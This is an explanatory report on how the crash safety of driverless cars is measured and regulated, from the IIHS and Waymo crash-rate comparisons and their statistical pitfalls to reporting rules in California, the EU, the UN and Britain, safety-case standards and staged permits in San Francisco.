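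The researchers then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They couldn't rely on repair costs, because a light bump can destroy a sensor. They always counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case on which they didn't. They judged 22% of the 736 crashes to be police-reportable, including some that they marked only as "maybe". Of the other companies, Cruise accounted for 50 of the 159, Zoox for 10 and the rest for 10, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

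The result depends on this judgment about which crashes are police-reportable. The researchers counted between 17% and 19% of crashes as police-reportable in the group that includes Waymo's driverless cars, so the 64 crashes must have come from a total of roughly 340 to 375. Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate when only the 64 are counted. If all the crashes were counted, the rate over 50 million miles would be about 7 per million miles, around 70% higher than the human rate of police-reported crashes.

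But mistakes in a few borderline cases would not reverse the finding. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 crashes, nearly half of those they left out.

### The rate and its interval

Waymo's 64 crashes in about 50 million miles are a rate of 1.28 per million miles. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The exact 95% Poisson interval for 64 events is 49.3 to 81.7, so the interval for Waymo's rate is 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles. The human count is so large that its random variation hardly matters. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could therefore be between about 60% and 76%.

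Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance at the overall rate, so Waymo's figure is probably based on two crashes as well. If so, one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and the confidence interval runs from 87% lower to nearly four times as high. The Austin result therefore doesn't show whether Waymo drives better or worse than humans there.

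The overall 68% reduction also seems to depend partly on pooling the cities. The human rate of 4.06 is all the human crashes divided by all the human miles, so each city counts in proportion to how much people drive there, not how much Waymo does. In 2024, Waymo drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.0 million in Los Angeles. Weighting the three cities' reductions by these distances gives about 61%, a rough estimate that assumes human drivers crash equally often in all three.

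The study also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Electrek points out that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. A robotaxi service may do more of its driving then, and the study had no data on human mileage by time of day to check this, so the higher share doesn't show that Waymo drives worse at night.

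Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied. In practice, the results cover Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in parts of four cities, running the software Waymo used up to the end of 2024. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in that period, so the results do not apply to the freeway construction zones that led to Waymo's 2026 recall. They also do not apply to Zoox's cars, which had ten police-reportable crashes over an unpublished distance. The researchers also warn that reading every narrative is not sustainable as fleets grow.

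### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's employees have published several studies of the company's crashes. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared different types of crash over 56.7 million miles with no human driver. The IIHS researchers took their Waymo mileage from that paper.

Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its Safety Impact page, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The comparison again covers only ordinary streets. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's own intervals do.

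| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in the worst crashes is the most impressive figure but also the least certain. It is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has a police report confirming the injury, so a late report could raise the count. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its vehicles have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

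Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 such injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. The IIHS results suggest that this is because an ADS can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the driver behind.

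Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate there is 84% below the human rate. The IIHS study counted police-reportable crashes instead of injury crashes, but the Austin result makes it even more likely that the earlier "4% higher" was due to chance.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but outsiders can check much of the work. The company publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted, with a number linking each crash to the federal file. The IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's choice of method, but not on its mileage, which both analyses take from the company. An error in the mileage would have to be large to change the conclusion. The two rates in the IIHS study would be equal only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

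### Crashes, vehicles and people

A crash rate for human drivers is comparable with an ADS fleet's rate only if it is based on the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes. Waymo gives the national totals for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. These totals give rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

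In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues concluded from over a million miles of test driving that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers in accidents per mile. Scanlon and colleagues list this study among those that mistakenly compared a human rate counted per crash with an automated driving system (ADS) rate counted per vehicle.

Correcting the unit would divide the result by about 1.8 and leave a range of roughly 8 to 2,200, so there must have been other problems. The most likely one is that California required companies to report damage of any amount, while human statistics generally leave out minor bumps. Very short distances can also produce very large ratios. If a company's car had one crash in its first 130 miles, its crash rate would be about 4,000 times a human rate of 1.9 per million miles.

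Counting injured people instead of crashed vehicles would make a fleet's injuries per mile fall as it grows, even if each car crashed just as often. A crash that hurts one person adds one injury and one crashed vehicle to the fleet's count if a robotaxi hits a private car, but one injury and two crashed vehicles if it hits another robotaxi from the same fleet. Collisions within the fleet become more common as it grows. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

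Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside, which could reduce injury crashes simply because there are fewer people to hurt. The company says that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain little of the reduction in injury crashes.

### Human crashes that nobody reports

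Police records miss many human crashes, and the two research groups adjust for this in opposite ways. Teoh and colleagues remove the ADS crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo doesn't change its own count but raises the human rate for injury crashes. It divides that rate by 0.68, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which makes the rate 47% higher.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, compared with 82% lower with the adjustment. The adjustment would matter much more for minor damage. Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study for both. The first figure would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

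Analysts can largely avoid underreporting by counting only severe crashes, such as those in which an airbag deploys, because people report a larger share of these. Waymo does not adjust for underreporting of airbag crashes, so it probably slightly underestimates its reduction in them. But severe crashes are also rarer. A fleet with Waymo's airbag crash rate would have, on average, only about three such crashes in its first 10 million miles.

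### Where, when and against whom

Human crash rates vary greatly within a city. Suppose that people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. The city-wide rate is then 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a different average:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles

If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, its crash rate is 7% higher than the citywide rate for human drivers but 38% lower than the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

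Chen and colleagues at Waymo developed this kind of weighting into what they call a dynamic benchmark. They divide the map into small cells, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight it by the miles the fleet drove there. Waymo uses this method on its page, but Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area.

This may partly explain why, in San Francisco, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. If Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense centre, comparing them with the whole area would have made them look worse than they were. The two figures also cover different periods and kinds of crash, which may also account for some of the gap.

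Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day. Chen and colleagues found that people crash more often late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than private cars do, the comparison is biased against them. Waymo's cities also get little snow, so neither its rate nor the human one includes much winter driving.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging how road safety changes when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. But someone could reasonably expect a machine to do as well as a sober and attentive driver, which is a stricter test. In 2021, Goodall estimated a crash rate for such a "model driver". He used studies that record people's everyday driving to work out how much each kind of bad driving raises the risk,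 and then lowered the average rate accordingly.

Based on the IIHS figures, if attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, their rate would be 2.03 per million miles, still above the upper end of Waymo's interval. They would have to crash 68% less often than average to match Waymo's 1.28. It is hard to establish whether they do, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

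Insurers know each car's model year, which makes it easier to compare self-driving cars with newer human-driven ones. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer vehicles had about 20% fewer injury claims than the overall population, so modern safety equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

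### Tesla and comparisons that fail both ways

Press reports have counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis over an estimated 800,000 miles, with safety monitors aboard. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, more than four times the human rate of 4.06 that the reports used for comparison. But the 14 crashes are those Tesla had to report to NHTSA, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police.

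If 22% of the Tesla crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, there were about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. The true share is probably higher, because Tesla launched its service just after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many of the most minor crashes. Even if there were exactly three, the 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 11 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to show whether Tesla's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. The monitors may also have prevented some crashes, and the mileage was an estimate.

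Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, have the opposite fault. Tesla promotes the system as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. But a person has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Suppose that the software alone would crash every 10,000 miles and the driver prevents 999 of every 1,000 crashes. Together they would crash once every 10 million miles, an excellent record, even though the software could not safely drive alone. Drivers may also switch the system off in difficult conditions, and those miles do not count towards its record.

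Motorhead argues that the system is getting worse, because airbag crashes away from highways rose by 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and crashes grew faster than mileage. The count alone is weak evidence, since more people may be using the system. Motorhead also reports that the share of miles driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42%. If these roads were three times as dangerous per mile as highways, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same. A much larger increase in the rate would need another explanation.

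The latest robotaxi figures are more informative. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, Tesla reported in October 2026 that its cars had driven more than 3.11 million miles since January without a monitor or any injuries. The 95% upper bound on the injury crash rate is then 0.96 per million miles. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin at 3.25 per million miles, including unreported crashes. At that rate, human drivers would average about ten injury crashes over Tesla's distance, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 25,000.

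This is much stronger evidence than the 380,000 miles that Tesla reported in July. It rightly excludes miles with a monitor, since the claim is about driverless cars. The remaining weakness is the human crash rate used for comparison, which Waymo calculated for its own mix of Austin streets. AutoGuide describes Tesla's service as limited to low-speed streets and parking lots. If the human injury crash rate there is less than about 30% of the rate Waymo calculated, Tesla's record would no longer show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. Tesla could settle this by publishing its mileage by location, as Waymo does.

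The federal file now contains 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. These speeds suggest that most of the crashes were minor, but they don't show how the cars would perform at 50 mph.

Searching only one part of the file also makes it easy to miss crashes. Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, had been in eight reported crashes. Four were in the ADS data, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four were in the driver-assistance data because they involved test cars with a person at the wheel. One of those happened at 53 mph, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the narratives of these four crashes, so nobody outside NHTSA and the company could classify them by the IIHS method, which relies on the narratives.

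### Reporting windows when the software changes

A crash rate also depends on the period an analyst chooses. Scanlon and colleagues describe several such reporting windows:

- One software version: this answers the question of most interest to regulators and passengers, but a version may not drive far enough before the next one replaces it.
- Fixed blocks of mileage: each block of, say, 50 million miles gives a separate rate, so readers can see a trend.
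- A rolling window: the analyst always uses the most recent miles, even if several versions drove them.
- All miles to date: this gives the narrowest interval but says least about the current software.

Scanlon and colleagues also allow for custom time windows, such as one that ends when the available human crash data end, since states often publish those data a year late. They recommend publishing results for more than one kind of window.

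Waymo mostly calculates its crash rates over all the miles it has driven, which can hide a rise or fall in the rate. A worked example on its page uses earlier totals of 71.1 million miles and 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed. By June 2026, the totals were 271.3 million miles and 80 crashes. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves 46 crashes over the 200.2 million miles in between.

| Miles driven | Airbag crashes | Rate per million miles (95% interval) |
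|---|---|---|
| First 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.67) |
| Next 200.2 million | 46 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.31) |
| All 271.3 million | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) |

The later rate is about half the earlier one, and the intervals don't overlap. Better software may explain the drop, but Waymo also expanded into new cities and districts, so the streets changed too. The overall rate of 0.29 is too high for the recent period and doesn't show the decline.

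A rise in the crash rate could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose Waymo's injury crash rate doubled over its next 20 million miles, producing 27 crashes instead of the roughly 13 its past record would predict. The rate for all miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, well within the current interval. The rate for the latest 20 million miles would be 1.35, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.96, so an analyst using a rolling window would see the change immediately.

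Waymo could now publish a separate crash rate for each quarter, because its fleet drives far enough in three months to have a meaningful number of injury crashes. The fleet had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 271 million by the end of June, so it drove roughly as far in those three months as in the whole period of the IIHS study. Rates for single versions of the driving system would be harder to check, because NHTSA lets companies keep the version confidential.

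### Deciding on the comparison in advance

Researchers from universities, insurers and ADS companies wrote the RAVE checklist to help others avoid these errors. Its recommendations cover study quality, openness and the interpretation of results. The most important ones for crash rates are to count the same outcomes on both sides of a comparison, match the driving conditions, and use the same units. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation.

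Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS study co-wrote the checklist with Waymo employees, so the two groups share more of their approach than a reader might assume. Similar results from both groups therefore don't test their shared assumptions, such as that Waymo's reports and mileage are complete. This overlap is not a reason to distrust either study.

An analyst who follows the checklist still has many choices to make. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally safe groups has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that looks significant at the 5% level. This risk grows as a company collects more data, which lets it make more comparisons. Chance does not plausibly explain Waymo's main results, since all 19 of the comparisons it publishes by city and outcome show reductions of at least 65%. But a company with a smaller advantage could pick its best city to report without anyone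 noticing.

Scanlon and colleagues advise evaluators to publish comparison rates and planned outcomes in advance, which would make this harder. They also want evaluators to state how they will adjust for location and how many miles they expect to need for a significant result, and to fix the reporting window before looking at the data. Waymo says it has already published the fatal crash rates for human drivers that it plans to use once it has driven enough miles.

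Tesla's two announcements show why the outcome being counted also needs to be fixed. In July, as Compton reported, the company announced zero "notable incidents", and in October it announced zero injuries. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, and injuries are the clearer measure. But if the October record had included a minor injury, the company could have gone back to "notable incidents" and reported zero again.

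## Reports to regulators and safety cases

A regulator can define what companies must count so that they can't change the definition. California did this for disengagements during test drives, and for about ten years its reports were the best-known public data on how often self-driving cars needed human help. The state dropped the reports in April 2026 after its regulator concluded that they gave little insight into safety.

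### What disengagement reports counted

California's regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The California Code of Regulations required companies to report who or what had initiated each disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and how many miles each vehicle had driven each month. Anyone could therefore calculate disengagements per mile, and the press used these rates to rank companies.

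In the reports for 2019, Baidu recorded 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo recorded 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200, and so ranked below Baidu. But the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 6 is 2.2 to 13.1, so Baidu's true rate could have been from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. Waymo's recorded rate is well inside that range.

The number of takeovers also depends on when a company tells its drivers to intervene, so more miles would not have made the comparison fair. For example, two companies might test the same software, which would cause a collision every 50,000 miles if nobody intervened. One company's drivers take over whenever they feel unsure, about every 1,000 miles. The other's wait until a collision looks likely, about every 25,000 miles. The second company would report a takeover rate 25 times lower, although its cars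 drive no better and its testing is more dangerous. Either company could also lower its rate by moving its tests from the city centre to quiet suburbs.

The reports also left out the most advanced cars, because companies had to file them only for vehicles in testing. Reported test mileage in California fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) says this was probably because Waymo had moved more of its driving into commercial service. When the best cars leave the data, the average for the remaining cars can get worse even if every car improves.

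### What California requires now

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. This description is broader than the legal definition, which suggests that companies probably also differed on what to count.

Under the new rules, companies must report:

- Crashes: the full report that they file under the federal Standing General Order, even if the federal government abolishes that order.
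- System failures: every takeover by a test driver in response to a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause.
- Immobilisations: every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it or retrieve it. The company must also say how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway.
- Hard braking, in testing only: a slowdown of at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher.
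- Automated miles, for each vehicle.

Crash reports to the California DMV follow the federal deadlines. Companies that are testing must file the other reports monthly, starting 120 days after the rules take effect, and commercial services must file them quarterly.

Company policy affects most of these events less than it affected disengagements. A braking sensor records the same deceleration whatever instructions the test driver was given, and other road users can see a stranded car. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV had previously learned of immobilisations only from social media and the news.

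The weak point is the definition of a system failure. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic while all its parts are working, a company could decide that nothing malfunctioned and report nothing. In its recall report on the freeway construction zones, for example, Waymo attributed the problem to the software's behaviour, not broken equipment. Under the old rule, a test driver's takeover to avoid such a zone clearly counted as a disengagement. The new definition does mention degraded performance, so the DMV could insist that companies report such cases, and it should say explicitly that it expects them to.

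The rules also set minimum test distances. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles with a driver aboard before its maker can apply to test it without one. Even if the car had no crashes over that distance, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. The minimum ensures some experience, but makers need other evidence to show that the car is safe.

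### ISO 21448 and the hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because a system's sensors or design are inadequate for a situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For a known hazardous scenario, such as low sun behind a traffic light, the developer can improve the system, test it again, or exclude the condition from the ODD. The developer has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long drives on varied routes and randomised simulation. This search never finds all of them, so the developer also has to argue that the risk from those remaining is acceptably low.

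Two numbers help with that argument. An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target states how much testing, with what result, would show that the system meets it. Take a car that sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and suppose that its developer will accept one injury crash from this cause per 10 million miles. Another vehicle is following closely 20% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 5% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting collisions injure someone. The probability that one needless braking event injures someone is then

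0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

The car may therefore brake needlessly at most once every 10,000 miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 miles without needless braking, whereas a direct test for injuries would need 30 million. This reduction in test miles depends entirely on the three probabilities. If following drivers fail to stop twice as often as assumed, a car that only just meets the braking limit will cause twice the acceptable number of injuries.

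The rate of failures from unknown causes is harder to estimate, but it can be estimated from the number of causes seen only once. If testers find twelve different causes of needless braking in 100,000 miles, and four of them appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the rate of braking from causes not yet seen is about 4 per 100,000 miles. With only four such causes, the estimate is rough, and it applies only to the kinds of road that the testers drove.

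### Safety cases under UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires the developer to collect such evidence in a safety case. An independent assessor must look for gaps in the argument, but the standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no list of road tests.

The standard also expects the developer to keep checking the claims after release through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurements cross the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to correct either the system or the argument. The needless braking example could give a claim like this:

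- Claim: on dry roads with speed limits of 35 to 45 mph, version 7 of the software brakes hard for no reason at most once every 10,000 miles.
- Evidence: 30,000 miles on randomly chosen routes without such an event, and simulated tests with shadows, steam and reflections.
- Assumptions: the test roads resemble those in service, and analysts can recognise needless braking in the logs.
- ODD limits: the claim does not cover wet roads or freeways, so the car also has to notice rain and end the trip safely.
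- Defeating observation: 16 or more such events in the first 100,000 miles of service. At the claimed limit we would expect 10, and the chance of 16 or more is about 5%.

Other observations would invalidate the safety case without crossing that threshold. A single log of the car continuing to drive through heavy rain would disprove the claim that it detects rain. If crash reports showed that drivers behind the car fail to stop three times as often as the injury calculation assumed, the injury rate could exceed its limit even with the braking rate within its own.

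In California's new braking reports, companies state what object made the car brake, and they can answer "no recognized object". The number of those answers is nearly the count needed for this claim. But companies file these reports only for test vehicles, so the regulator stops receiving the count once the car enters commercial service.

The California DMV now requires companies applying for a deployment permit to describe their safety case, and it may ask outside experts to review it. The DMV did not choose one standard, because it believes no single standard covers automated driving. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, since developers have to revise the case throughout a system's life. Companies have to explain how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to submit all of the evidence. This keeps the documents manageable, but a reviewer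 who sees only the description cannot check whether the 30,000 miles included no needless braking.

### International, European and British rules

The UN regulation for driverless systems will require manufacturers to notify the authorities of safety-relevant events that occur in service. This duty does not apply yet, because the period for objections runs until the end of January 2027.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has been in force since 2022. Its original text requires manufacturers to notify authorities of safety-critical events without delay, to report within a month any other events that need a remedy, and to submit a yearly report. The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance in service agrees with the assessment made before approval. This comparison follows the same idea as a safety performance indicator, and its result goes to the authority.

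Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or to give false safety information. The Act leaves most of the detail about company reports to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

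| Rules | Events | Exposure | Conditions | Updates | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures; hard braking in testing | Miles per vehicle | ODD in the permit; time and place of most events | New approval for more areas, road types or hours, or a new vehicle model | The reporting provisions do not require it |
| UN regulation | Safety-relevant events in service | No reports due yet | ODD declared by the manufacturer | Part of the manufacturer's safety management | No reports due yet |
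| EU, original 2022 text | Safety-critical events at once, others within a month or yearly | Hours or distance, for yearly rates | ODD in the approval | Authority reviews changes that affect the approval | Reports go to authorities |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Places and circumstances in the authorisation | Company must keep the vehicle up to the legal test | Government must publish a yearly report on overall performance |

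California's list of changes that need approval does not include a new software version. A company can replace the software in every car, and the quarterly totals will not show which version drove which miles.

### TRL's proposals for Britain

Two years before the British Act, the government asked the research company TRL how a regulator could measure safety in service. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) recommends combining lagging indicators, such as collisions, with leading ones, such as near misses and traffic offences, rather than relying on crash statistics alone.

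Leading indicators such as near misses help with small samples. If a fleet has 100 near misses per million miles, its operator could estimate that rate to within about 20% after the first million miles, when there might have been only two collisions. Perren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how well near misses predict collisions, and they want data collection to start early so that researchers can find out. Until then, a falling near-miss rate is only weak evidence of a falling crash rate.

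Regulators also want results broken down by the conditions that affect risk. This makes comparisons fairer but the samples smaller. A million miles divided equally among four road types, three kinds of weather, and day and night leaves about 42,000 miles in each of the 24 groups. Even if a group had no collisions, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate would be about 72 per million miles.

The TRL team sets no threshold for acceptable risk. It follows the Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed the law in Britain, in treating this as a political decision. The regulator would develop the targets and collect matching data on human drivers, probably by fitting cameras and sensors to ordinary cars. But the manufacturer would process its own data, calculate its own indicators and merely inform the regulator. That arrangement needs an audit of the raw logs, since a manufacturer could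 remove inconvenient near misses by labelling them false alarms.

### San Francisco's staged permits

SFCTA proposes five stages with specific thresholds, from testing with a driver to unrestricted commercial service. The first driverless stage would allow 50 vehicles per 250,000 residents, at up to 25 mph, in the evening and mainly in quiet districts. To advance, a company would have to drive a minimum number of miles and stay below set rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, long stops and obstructions of emergency crews.

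SFCTA takes its crash thresholds from national statistics for human drivers and calls them placeholders. They are 132 crashes with only property damage, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. As they stand, a good system would fail them. Waymo's cars had about 700 reportable crashes per 100 million miles up to 2024, roughly five times the property-damage threshold, but most were trivial and its rate of police-reportable crashes was well below that of human drivers. SFCTA recognises that human crashes go unreported and says that a real scheme would need local rates measured on a comparable basis.

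Because the public data were too poor, the authority tried the scheme on an invented company, Omicron. Omicron had one minor collision in 309,000 driverless miles. This rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles exceeded the threshold, so Omicron was given provisional status. But a company whose true rate was equal to the threshold would have a 33% chance of at least one collision in that distance. After a single collision, the calculated rate stays above the threshold until the fleet has driven 758,000 miles.

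Omicron then had to report a declining rate each quarter until it was back under the threshold. It did this just by driving further without another collision. Its rate was 77 by the end of the stage, although nothing in the simulation required the software to improve. An unsafe company could also pass by luck. A fleet needs 5 million driverless miles before the last stage, and a fleet whose death rate was ten times the threshold would have about a 51% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

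SFCTA partly answers this by describing the scheme as risk management, which limits how many people a bad system could harm, rather than statistical proof of safety. A regulator would also have discretion to excuse a collision that no driver could have avoided. For managing risk, frequent events are more useful than collisions. Omicron's cars made 63 stops of more than two minutes in the same 309,000 miles, enough for a fairly precise rate, and these stops later delayed its move to the last stage by a year and a half.

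### The dispute over disclosure

Outside researchers want self-driving vehicle companies to publish mileage and crash details. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) complains that reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, are heavily redacted. Some of the companies' confidentiality claims have been under review for more than three years. SFCTA wants public reports that leave out only personal information.

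Some of the arguments for confidentiality are good. Rivals could learn from trip records where demand is, and California's coordinates, which have four decimal places, locate a car to within about 11 metres and could identify a passenger's home. But calculating a crash rate doesn't require trip records, and Waymo already publishes its mileage by city without apparent harm to its business. For privately owned cars, California's rules protect privacy by letting manufacturers leave out the time, place and vehicle number of a stop or system failure.

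Perren and colleagues propose a compromise in which each manufacturer sees its own comparison with human drivers, while the public sees only combined figures for all companies. This would hide the differences that passengers care about most. If one company drives 90% of the miles with one crash per million miles, and another drives the rest with five, the combined rate is 1.4. The second company's passengers could not tell from this figure that its cars crash five times as often as the first company's.

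Regulators also need more than a company's own account of a crash. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Under the new rules, the DMV can demand camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise crash, the dragging came after the first impact, so the DMV should also ask for recordings from after the collision.

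Publishing a fixed threshold creates a different risk, because companies can aim for the number, as developers do with a fixed driving test. A remote operator could stay under a two-minute limit by moving each stranded car a few metres after 110 seconds. A developer could reduce reports of hard braking by capping deceleration at 5 m/s². The car would then need about 24 metres to stop from 35 mph, instead of 15 metres at 8 m/s², and might hit someone it could have avoided.

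Regulators should publish their thresholds, even though secrecy would prevent some of this, because companies are entitled to know the standard they have to meet and the public needs to be able to check that the regulator applies it evenly. The measures should be hard to game all at once. A cap on braking would lower the braking count but probably raise the number of collisions, and a car that keeps moving a few metres would still appear in complaints from fire crews. Police notices help for the same reason. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has to send it to the DMV within 72 hours. A company also gains less by staying just below a threshold if the threshold leads to an inspection of the logs instead of an automatic pass or fail.
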